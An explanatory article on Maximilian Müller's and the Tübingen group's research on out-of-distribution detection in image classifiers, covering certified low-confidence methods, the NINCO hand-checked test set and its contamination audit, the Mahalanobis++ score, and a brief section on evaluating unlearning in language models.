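# Maximilian Müller's research on out-of-distribution detection: its claims, evidence and critics

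## Overconfident classifiers and the Tübingen group's work on them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories a machine learning model has learned. Maximilian Müller, who completed a doctorate at the University of Tübingen in February 2026, works on this problem for image classifiers. His adviser, Matthias Hein, leads a group that has published on it since 2018. In papers with Hein, one of them also with Julian Bitterwolf, Müller argues that researchers should test detectors on images checked by hand, and that simple detectors work well on large pretrained models once users correct a known fault. Both arguments follow years of work in Tübingen on the more basic question of why classifiers give confident answers to inputs unrelated to their classes.

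### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into one raw score, called a logit, per class. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities cover only the classes in the training set, so a classifier with ten classes, dog and truck among them, divides its full probability among those ten even when the picture shows a chimpanzee. A picture of a dog is in-distribution (ID) for this classifier. In Müller's papers, an image counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it contains no object from any of the classes, though some critics define the term differently.

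An OOD detector scores each input and rejects those that score below a threshold. The usual baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's highest class probability.

Researchers report a detector's errors in two ways. For the false positive rate (FPR), they set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, then measure the share of OOD images it wrongly accepts. If 950 of 1,000 ID images pass and 530 of 1,000 OOD images also pass, the FPR is 53%. The other measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD images at the threshold a user would choose.

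Detectors also differ in which part of the network they use. The last layer before classification produces a long list of numbers, called features, from which a final linear step computes the logits. MSP uses only the logits, while the Mahalanobis score, which is central to Müller's later work, uses the features. It measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, scaled by how much features vary within classes. Both scores are post-hoc, meaning that a user can add them to a trained model without retraining it. Other detectors require their own training, usually with examples of images that the model should reject.

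### Müller's aims

Müller gives a practical motive for his research in *Maximilian Müller*, his profile on the university's website. He writes that modern classifiers make overly confident predictions on data unlike their training data, and that a safe system in a critical setting must be able to flag inputs it cannot process properly. His usual example is medicine. His profile at ELLIS, the European research network that co-supervised his doctorate, is also titled *Maximilian Müller* and lists three difficulties in medicine: classes that closely resemble one another, noisy data, and many examples of some conditions but few of others.

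The finished thesis is broader than that plan. Müller (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection, Sharpness, and Unlearning*, treats OOD detection as one of three perspectives on robustness and trustworthiness. The part on OOD detection contains NINCO, a hand-checked test set, and Mahalanobis++, a corrected form of the Mahalanobis score. The second part concerns sharpness, which describes how steeply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. Müller found that sharpness could not reliably predict how well a model performs on new data, although many researchers have supposed that models in flat regions perform better. He also found that a popular training method designed to seek flat regions kept its benefits when he applied its key step only to the network's normalisation layers, which hold roughly 0.1% of the parameters according to his own list, *Publications*. The third part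 covers unlearning, the removal of knowledge from language models.

### Confidence far from the training data

In early work from the group, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explained one source of overconfidence mathematically in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2019. They studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

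Multiplying any input by a growing factor moves it outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it must eventually enter one it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes linearly with the factor. One class's logit almost always has the largest slope, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to the factor.

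The softmax turns that growing lead into near-certainty. With two classes and a gap of 1 between their logits, confidence in the leading class is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Ignoring the constants, multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 99.995%, even though the input looks no more like a member of the class. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence tends to 1 in this way for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region concerned, a condition they considered very weak.

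Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to temper confidence, does not help, because scaling the input further cancels the effect. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the scaled inputs receive high confidence. The theorem does not extend to radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples. The same paper proves that these networks approach equal probabilities for all classes. The proof of the theorem concerns the classifier's output, so it leaves open what a score based on features could do.

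A more important limit, which Hein and colleagues state, is that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so a real image cannot be scaled indefinitely. They therefore tested the construction experimentally. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, random noise had to be scaled up by a median factor of only 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the classifier still assigned confidence above 95% to 99.9% of the resulting images.

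Their remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), was to train the network on noise. Half of each training batch consists of noise images. For each one, the procedure searches for a nearby variant on which the network is most confident, then trains the network to be less confident on it. On CIFAR-10, the share of overconfident predictions in the rescaling test fell to 3.4%, and the error on ordinary test images did not rise. The FPR dropped from 78% to 12% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 71.5% to 71.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs from other classes. Noise had trained the network to reject images that don't look like photographs of objects, which did little to help it reject photographs of unfamiliar objects.

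### Certified low confidence

ACET also came with no proof that confidence would stay low when an image was changed slightly. Its search for the worst variant of an image may miss it, and an attacker may search harder. The group next calculated an upper bound on confidence that holds for any small change to the image.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this with interval bounds. They let every pixel vary by a small amount, up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for CIFAR-10, and carried the resulting ranges through the network. Suppose a unit doubles one input and subtracts another. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, its output is 0.7. If each input may vary by 0.01, the output must lie between 0.67 and 0.73. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the process continues to the logits, whose ranges give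 an upper bound on confidence. Their training method, GOOD, lowers this bound on a large set of outlier images. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the trained CIFAR-10 model's confidence in every class provably stayed below 22.7% under any permitted change. Complete uncertainty among ten classes would be 10%.

The guarantee worked much better on some tasks than on others. With house numbers as the ID data, the certified AUROC (computed with the highest confidence that each altered OOD image could reach) was at least 0.97 on all four unseen test sets, and accuracy did not suffer. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, applying the guarantee to every training outlier cut the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images to 0.70, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues traced the loss to outlier images that showed CIFAR-10 classes, because the network could lower its confidence on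 those only by also lowering it on genuine ID images. Exempting the hardest fifth of the outliers raised the AUROC to 0.86, with a certified value of 0.42. That certified value is worse than guessing, but it assumes an attack on every OOD image. Under actual attacks, the AUROC of a leading uncertified method fell from 0.92 to 0.11.

GOOD also works only with fairly shallow networks, because the ranges widen with each layer and soon become too loose to be useful. It reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, when a standard deeper network reached 95%. The 2020 comparison partly obscured this drawback because every method in it used a similar network.

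Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed most of that drawback by using two networks. A small certified network estimates the probability P that an input is in-distribution, and a classifier of any design assigns the class probabilities. The combined model, ProoD, multiplies each class probability by P and shares the remaining 1 − P equally among the classes. A low P therefore limits the final confidence, however confident the classifier is. With ten classes and a certified ceiling of 0.1 on P, the final confidence cannot exceed 0.19.

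The design also avoids the overconfidence described by the 2019 theorem. Meinke and colleagues required all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. As an input moves outward and the values feeding that layer grow, P falls towards zero, and the final probabilities become equal for all classes.

ProoD kept 94.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.01% for the ordinary classifier. Its AUROC against house numbers was 0.98 on unaltered images, but the certified value was only 0.53. A model trained on nine kinds of animals from ImageNet did better, with a certified value of 0.67 against pictures of aircraft. For a CIFAR-100 classifier facing CIFAR-10 images, the certified value was 0.17. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method of the time, including theirs, could give a meaningful bound on the FPR under attack. The certificate therefore gives no useful guarantee at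 the threshold used to report most OOD results. It covers only small pixel changes to OOD images, and the training still needs a suitable set of outliers.

### Training with outlier images

Both certified methods relied on outlier images, as did much of the field. The best-known technique is Outlier Exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It trains a classifier to recognise its normal classes and to give them all roughly equal probability on a large, varied set of outlier images. Competing methods add a "background" class for the outliers, or train a separate binary discriminator to tell ID images from outliers.

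In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues examined how much these methods differ. AUROC and FPR depend only on how a score ranks images, so two scores that always produce the same ranking are equivalent as detectors. They worked out how each method would rank images if training succeeded perfectly. Several turned out to estimate the same quantity, the probability P that an input is ID rather than an outlier. Outlier Exposure combines P with the classifier's confidence, using the same formula that is built into ProoD.

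The analysis also covered detectors that model the density of the training data and reject improbable images. These are equivalent to a discriminator between ID images and uniform noise. Being able to tell photographs from noise is little help in recognising a photograph of a new kind of object, which helps explain why density models had done poorly and also fits the ACET results on CIFAR-100.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with the same architecture and outlier collection. The table gives each method's false positive rate (FPR), in per cent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

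| Method | Mean of seven OOD test sets | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 |
| Background class, highest ordinary class probability | 16.5 | 7.5 | 55.2 |
| Classifier and discriminator trained together | 16.0 | 8.6 | 58.8 |

Training with outliers clearly helps, and the choice among these methods matters little. However, the averages make all of them look better than they are, because they include easy test cases such as noise. On CIFAR-100, more than half of the OOD images still passed as in-distribution. With the datasets reversed, Outlier Exposure did worse than training without outliers, with 85% passing against 81%. The theory's equivalences hold for ideally trained models, and it sets no limit on errors when the test images differ from the training outliers. Users also have to collect the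 outliers and retrain the model.

### Detecting rare tissue from ten samples

Müller studied outlier training when only a few relevant outliers are available. In *LoGex*, Müller and Hein (2024) started with 129,364 image tiles of skin tissue in 16 classes. They kept four common classes with more than 1,000 training images each and cut the other twelve to ten images each. To make the task difficult, they split similar-looking tissues between the common and rare groups. The model had to classify the common tissues and flag the rare ones, but did not have to name the rare ones.

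That modest goal is what makes synthetic images useful. An artificial image that blends two rare tissues is a poor example of either, but it can still teach a model what does not belong to the common classes. LoGex produces and uses such images in four steps:

1. Train an auxiliary classifier on all 16 classes, including the ten-image ones.
2. Adapt Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to tissue images by training a small set of added weights on the rare samples only. Leaving out the common classes reduces the risk of mixing their features into the output.
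3. Generate 100 images per rare class, adjusting the generator's starting noise until the auxiliary classifier gives the intended class at least 40% confidence.
4. Train a final classifier on the real and synthetic images together, and use the summed probability of the twelve rare classes as the OOD score.

LoGex lowered the FPR to 16.3%, from 25.1% for ordinary training with the same score, while balanced accuracy on the common classes stayed at about 97%. AUROC changed much less, rising from 0.950 to 0.963. Without the guidance in step three, the FPR was 19.3%. The reported margins of error for the versions with and without guidance overlap, so the benefit of guidance for detection is less certain than that of the method as a whole. Guidance clearly improved the images, however. A classifier trained on the full original dataset recognised the intended tissue in 79% of the guided images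 and 31% of the unguided ones.

The final classifier still identified the individual rare tissues poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 55%, which supports the decision to flag them instead. But the rare test images came from the same twelve classes as the training samples. The result shows that a model can learn to flag known rare tissue from very little data, but the test did not measure how it would handle a disease missing from the training set.

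LoGex trains a detector for one task, whereas Müller's ImageNet work mostly applies post-hoc scores to existing models. In the same year, *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) analysed a large pool of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and found that the kind of pretraining strongly affected which score worked. The tissue data gave an early sign that such scores do not work everywhere, since the Mahalanobis score, measured against the common classes, had an FPR of 53% there, compared with 31% for MSP. Müller and Hein suspected that the dataset was too small to give the Mahalanobis score reliable estimates of class averages and variation.

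## The case for clean test images

Error rates for OOD detection are unreliable if some of the OOD test images show objects from the classifier's own classes. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts a false positive. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found this fault, known as ID contamination, in most of the test sets then used for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is the usual ID dataset for large image classifiers. Their paper, *In or Out?*, to which Bitterwolf and Müller contributed equally, also provides a new test set and advice on scoring.

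### The audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each test set and checked them by eye for ID objects. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. Several of the sets come from ImageNet-21K, the parent collection of about 21,000 classes.

| Test set | Source of the images | Share showing an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Photographs of scenes | 59.5% |
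| Species | iNaturalist, a site for wildlife observations | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | An earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Photographs sorted by surface pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | The Open Images collection | 4.9% |
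| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With 400 images per set, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, far too small to explain the high figures.

Some of the contamination is categorical, meaning that a class in the test set overlaps with an ImageNet-1K class. The hayfield class in Places, for example, overlaps with ImageNet-1K's hay class, and fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with its mushroom class. The rest is incidental, meaning that the label is OOD but the picture also contains an ID object. A photograph of the sky may include a plane, a table knife may lie beside a plate, and the "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras.

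Comparing class names can remove only categorical contamination. Other researchers had already dropped four overlapping classes from Textures, including "honeycombed", but 20.0% of the remaining images still showed ID objects. Names don't reliably reveal categorical overlap either. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. WordNet does not place "police dog" above or below any other class of dog, but most ImageNet pictures of police dogs show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

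### How contamination distorts results

Contaminated test images can cause a benchmark to penalise a model for correctly recognising an object. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet-1K class, but flying foxes are not. A vision transformer (ViT) recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the benchmark counted an error. ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so the benchmark counted a correct rejection.

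Contamination also raises the recorded FPR of every detector, by an amount that simple arithmetic can estimate. Let p be the contaminated share of a test set and f the detector's true FPR on the remaining images. If the threshold accepts stray ID images at the usual 95% rate, then

recorded FPR = 0.95p + (1 − p)f

A perfect detector has an f of zero, but on Species, where p is 0.57, its measured FPR would still be 0.95 × 0.57, or about 54%. Contamination also shrinks the measured differences between detectors. Two detectors with true FPRs of 20% and 40% would have measured FPRs of about 63% and 71% on Species, reducing the gap from 20 points to about 9.

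Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by testing a ViT on the same samples before and after removing the contaminated images. On Species, the FPR of the MSP baseline fell from 66.2% to 40.7%, a drop of 25.6 points before rounding. The FPR of the Mahalanobis score fell by 33.2 points, from 49.5% to 16.3%. On Places, the two scores had almost equal FPRs before cleaning, at 59.5% for MSP and 58.3% for Mahalanobis. After cleaning, the gap widened, with MSP at 39.9% and Mahalanobis at 32.0%.

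The Mahalanobis score's original 49.5% on Species is below the 54% that the formula gives for a perfect detector, so the assumed 95% acceptance rate is too high for these images. Many stray objects are in the background or partly hidden, which probably makes them harder to recognise than the subject of a typical ImageNet photograph. The published figures imply that the Mahalanobis score accepted about 75% of the stray ID images and MSP about 86%. The Mahalanobis score therefore gained more than MSP from cleaning because it was better at rejecting genuine OOD images. Unlike the ViT in the flying fox example, it did not recognise more of the stray objects. Even so, the distortion was large. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the recorded false positives contained ID objects.

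### Building NINCO

The replacement test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues argued that people had to check the images by hand, because software that could remove every ID object and keep the difficult OOD images would already have solved the problem that the test set poses.

Müller and his colleagues first chose candidate classes and used WordNet definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia to decide whether each was OOD. They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible, if they could not tell whether one was present, or if the intended OOD object was missing, as in wildlife pictures of tracks or remains.

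Under the NINCO rule, an image that fits even one name of an ID class cannot count as OOD. ImageNet classes often have several names, which do not always mean the same thing. The orangutan class includes both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", but the Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. Sumatran orangutans still fit the first name, so they are excluded. The northern elephant seal does count as OOD for the sea lion class, partly because it lacks a sea lion's external ears. The rule makes each recorded mistake easier to interpret, but it also leaves out borderline cases that a deployed system would meet.

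The choice of classes is a larger limitation. Bitterwolf and colleagues picked them to be varied and difficult, and acknowledged that nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter. Of the 64 classes, 37 consist of iNaturalist wildlife pictures, and many of the others show food or household objects. An average over NINCO therefore mostly reflects performance on unfamiliar animals and plants, and is weak evidence about performance on, say, medical scans.

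Careful inspection can also miss ID objects. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 474 images from ImageNet-1K's validation set that earlier annotators had judged to belong to none of its classes. They found a valid ID object in 197 of them, or 42%. These images were unusually doubtful, so the rate does not apply to NINCO, but the result shows the value of a second, independent check.

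### Results for each class

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend calculating the FPR separately for each NINCO class and publishing all 64 results. They summarize these with the mean FPR, which weights every class equally. The individual results matter because the mix of OOD inputs in real use is usually unknown. A user can look up the classes closest to their application, and a researcher can see whether a new method helps broadly or only on easy classes.

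Their best combination in 2023 was the Mahalanobis score with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Its mean FPR was 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for MSP on the same model. Results varied widely by class. The detector rejected every picture of sweet peas and California pitcher plants but accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions.

A ViT trained to name ImageNet-21K classes correctly labelled 92% of the same fur seal pictures, so they show enough detail to identify the animals, though people might also struggle with them. It is harder to excuse the detector for accepting 84% of donuts, which the network confused with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

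In all of these cases, the detector fails by accepting a picture it should reject. ImageNet-1K has no donut class, so the classifier cannot label a donut correctly, and donuts do not affect its measured accuracy. If a classifier mistakes one of its own classes for another, such as a bagel for a pretzel, that is a classification error, which NINCO does not measure.

NINCO also changed the ranking of methods. ViM, which combines features and logits, was the best method for the same ViT on the older, contaminated sets, but the Mahalanobis score was best on NINCO. Cleaning does not fully explain the change, because the two methods tied at an average FPR of 22.4% on the cleaned samples of the older sets. The choice of OOD classes also affected the ranking.

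### Seventeen simple tests

Alongside the photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues supplied 17 OOD unit tests, each with 400 synthetic images that any good detector should reject. The images include plain black, white and grey images, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an FPR of 20% on plain colours would be alarming but would barely affect an average over many classes.

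Many detectors that did well on photographs failed these tests. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and a variant called relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 models. On a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image but only 2.8% of images in a single random colour, so a test on random colours alone would not have revealed the problem. MSP on the same network rejected all the black, white and grey images.

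A broken camera or a covered lens could produce such images in practice. The failures also depend on the model. The Mahalanobis score passed all 17 tests with the pretrained ViT. Müller later linked this brittleness to violations of the score's statistical assumptions.

### Use by other researchers

NINCO has become a common test set, but researchers have followed the rest of the advice less consistently. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark collection, includes NINCO alongside SSB and Textures, according to Rozumnyi and colleagues. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested a new detector on NINCO, ImageNet-OOD (also hand-checked) and ImageNet-O. They described the categories in all three as disjoint from the ID classes, although the 2023 audit had found ID objects in a fifth of its ImageNet-O sample.

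*COSTARR* (2025), which also proposes a detector, applies the audit more strictly. Its main results exclude every dataset with more than 20% contamination, which rules out nine of the eleven audited sets. It reports some of the excluded sets separately for comparison with earlier work. It also examined Places images and found clear overlap with ImageNet training images, which partly confirms the audit.

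*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) cites the audit as a precedent in discussing a different form of contamination, in which classes meant to be unseen remain in the data used to fit the detector.

Bitterwolf and colleagues had released the 2,715 OOD images that remained after their audit. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined these cleaned images into one test set and used it alongside NINCO. Among the 21 post-hoc detectors they tried with EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, the lowest FPR was 12.2% on the cleaned images and 16.9% on NINCO, but 40.2% on the uncleaned Species set. Müller's Mahalanobis++ score gave the best result on both clean sets.

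The 16.9% is not directly comparable with the 27.5% from 2023, because Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled all NINCO images instead of averaging over classes. It also doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved, because the same network's lowest FPR was 65.0% on a test set they built from 655 mislabelled ImageNet validation images. They built this set partly because they suspected that images taken from other sources differ in appearance from ImageNet's own.

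### A similar problem in unlearning

Müller also examined evaluation methods in his research on unlearning in language models. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that models could pass accepted unlearning tests while retaining the knowledge. Many tests ask each question in only one form and score the answer with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer in the same order. A correct answer in different words can therefore look like forgetting. Singh and colleagues used another language model to judge whether answers were correct, and asked each question in up to 15 paraphrases, with and without unrelated questions and answers before it. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. They also built a dataset, Less Prominent Facts, with 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain, on five historical topics such as the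 Cod Wars. The stricter protocol revealed more remaining knowledge for every method they tested on it. Their own method, JensUn, cut the share of facts a small Llama model could recall from 76% to zero, while two competing methods left 32%. On RWKU, an existing benchmark, JensUn gave the best overall balance between forgetting and usefulness, though the model still answered 6.1% of the direct questions and 16.3% of the fill-in-the-blank ones. The experiments covered only single-turn questions and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

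## The case for simple detectors on large pretrained models

Müller's second main argument is that simple post-hoc scores work well on large pretrained classifiers. In the 2023 NINCO results, the Mahalanobis score did best on one ViT but much worse on other networks of similar accuracy, and often failed the unit tests. Müller and Hein looked for the cause in two further papers, the second of which contains a one-line correction that improved the score's performance on almost every network they tried.

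### How the score works

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score in 2018. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its feature vector, typically a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers.
2. Average the vectors of each class to obtain the class mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class. Use the differences from all classes together to estimate one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much features vary in each direction.
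4. For a new image with feature vector φ, compute the squared distance to every class mean, d_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c). The score is minus the smallest of these distances.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where features usually vary little. If features typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another, a deviation of 5 units adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second.

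The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. In practice they have to share it, because a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has about half a million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from the roughly 1,300 training images in an ImageNet-1K class.

Jie Ren and colleagues introduced a variant called the relative Mahalanobis score in 2021. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to this Gaussian from the distance to each class. Deviations that have little to do with class then largely cancel out, which should help detect OOD images that resemble ID classes.

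### Training recipes that break the score

In their 2024 study, Müller and Hein tested how training affects these scores, using 296 vision transformers that other researchers had trained. 222 of them were trained on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K under many different settings. The rest started from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. All 296 had a final round of training, called fine-tuning, on ImageNet-1K.

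Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K gave the best results. With the Mahalanobis score, the best of them had a false positive rate below 30% on NINCO. With the highest logit as the score, ViT-B/16 networks with the same pretraining had rates of roughly 45% to 60%.

In the unit tests, however, the Mahalanobis detector's performance varied sharply with the fine-tuning learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.01, most of the ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a Mahalanobis FPR near zero on the synthetic images. At 0.03, all of them had an FPR of at least 30%, and many had a much higher FPR. Accuracy was a poor guide to which networks would fail, since some that failed were among the most accurate in the study, at over 84%. The highest-logit score detected the synthetic images almost perfectly at both rates.

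Müller and Hein recommended pretraining on ImageNet-21K with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), choosing the network with the best pretraining accuracy, and fine-tuning it at the lower learning rate. They suspected that weight decay gives the features a helpful structure and that the lower rate preserves it. This advice is useful to people who train their own networks, but many users download finished ones.

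### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced the uneven results to the lengths of the feature vectors. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Its Mahalanobis FPR on NINCO was 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for a less accurate ViT (84.5%).

If a class's feature vectors were Gaussian, they would have nearly the same length, because the random variations in many directions average out. Müller and Hein proved a bound on how far the squared length is likely to differ from ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ), the squared length of the class mean plus the total variance. With 1,000 independent Gaussian features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, about 95% of vectors have lengths between 30.2 and 33.0. The lengths of SwinV2-B's vectors varied far more than they would under its fitted Gaussians. They had heavy tails, meaning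 many extreme values, and some classes had much longer vectors than others.

The assumption that all classes share one covariance also fitted SwinV2-B badly. On a measure of how far each class's variance departs from the shared estimate, where 0 is a perfect match, SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the ViT 0.05.

A two-feature example shows how the length of a feature vector can distort the score. Suppose two classes have means at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the covariance is the identity matrix, so the formula gives ordinary squared distance. A black image barely activates the network and has the feature vector (0.5, 0.5). Its squared distance to either mean is 3.5² + 0.5² = 12.5. An image from the first class has an unusually long feature vector, (8, 0), and its squared distance to the class mean is 4² = 16. Any threshold that accepts this image also accepts the black one.

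Dividing every vector, including the class means, by its length moves the black image to about (0.71, 0.71) and both the genuine image and its class mean to (1, 0). If the covariance is left unchanged for simplicity, the squared distance becomes 0.59 for the black image and 0 for the genuine one, so a threshold can separate them.

Müller and Hein found the same effect in SwinV2-B by rescaling the feature vectors of NINCO images while leaving the ID images alone. The detector rejected every NINCO image when they doubled the vectors, and accepted every one when they halved them or set them to zero, even though the zero vector represents no class.

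Short vectors help explain the failed unit tests, because plain or nearly uniform images often produce weak activations. They explain less about photographs of unfamiliar objects. On many networks, NINCO images had longer vectors than ImageNet images, contrary to earlier reports that OOD vectors are usually shorter. Detection probably also suffers on photographs because ID images from classes with long vectors receive large distances, and the threshold must be loose enough to accept most of them. Consistent with this, the ID images that SwinV2-B's detector wrongly rejected came from more classes after rescaling (728 of the 1,000, up from 634).

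### Results for Mahalanobis++

The correction, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before any other calculation. The user estimates the class means and covariance from the rescaled training vectors, then rescales each new image's feature vector before scoring it. The method needs no retraining or OOD examples, and it has no settings to tune.

Müller and Hein tested it on 44 public ImageNet models. Over five OOD test sets, the mean FPR fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the score improved on 41 of the 44 models. The 2023 audit had found many ID objects in some of those test sets, so the NINCO results, which show a larger gain, from 53.8% to 42.9%, are better evidence. The table gives NINCO FPRs, in per cent, for four networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and for the whole group.

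| Model | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 38.7 | 34.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 21.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 48.2 | 58.2 | 31.3 | 48.2 | 34.4 |
| ViT-B16-augreg | 56.8 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| Mean of all 44 | 58.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |

Rescaling worsened the performance of ViT-B16-augreg, the ViT that gave the best results in 2023. "Augreg" refers to its training recipe, a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation that produces vectors of nearly equal length. Rescaling therefore had little to correct, and it discarded whatever useful information the lengths held. All three models that got worse on NINCO were augreg networks.

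The augreg2 version started from the same pretrained network and differs only in its fine-tuning. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its uncorrected FPR was more than twice as high. Rescaling removed most of that gap. Rescaling is a sensible default for a user who cannot inspect or repeat the training, because it raises the FPR by a few points on a network where the uncorrected detector already works well and lowers it by more than 20 points on one where it works badly.

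The evidence on unit tests is less uniform. Rescaling cut the number of failed tests from 5, 10 and 14 to zero on the three models that Müller and Hein highlight. It also reduced failures on most of the 39 models in their full results, but 20 still failed at least one of the 17 tests. Of the 18 models trained only on ImageNet-1K, 16 failed at least one test after rescaling, compared with 4 of the 21 trained on larger collections.

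Mahalanobis++ also had a lower FPR than SSD+, a detector that requires its own training, but most of the gap comes from the network. SSD+ with a ResNet-50 had an FPR of 65.7% at best, while Mahalanobis++ had 18.4% with ConvNeXtV2-L. With an ordinary ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR of 61.0% on NINCO. Müller and Hein present the comparison with SSD+ as showing an advantage of post-hoc scores, which users can attach to the best network available.

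### Later tests of the claim

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, question whether every network needs the same rescaling. They replace z/‖z‖, where z is the feature vector, with z/‖z‖^β. A β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and a β of 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Values in between shrink differences in length without removing them, so at β = 0.5, lengths of 4 and 16 become 2 and 4. Negative values increase the differences.

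They tried values of β from −2 to 2 and found that the best one varied widely across models and test sets. A user without OOD examples cannot search for the best β directly, so they devised a rule that uses only ID data. For each β, the rule multiplies two quantities: the number of directions in which features vary around a typical point, and how quickly the variation within classes falls off from the strongest direction to the weakest. It then picks the β at which this product has its clearest peak or trough.

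On NINCO, the mean FPR over 21 models was 46.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score, 45.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 44.5% with the chosen β. The relative score had a lower mean FPR than all three, at 42.8%, without any rescaling. On ViT-B16-augreg, the FPR was 40.5% for the plain score, 48.1% for Mahalanobis++ and 41.7% with the chosen β. On a large EVA02 network, though, the chosen β did worse than both the plain score and Mahalanobis++.

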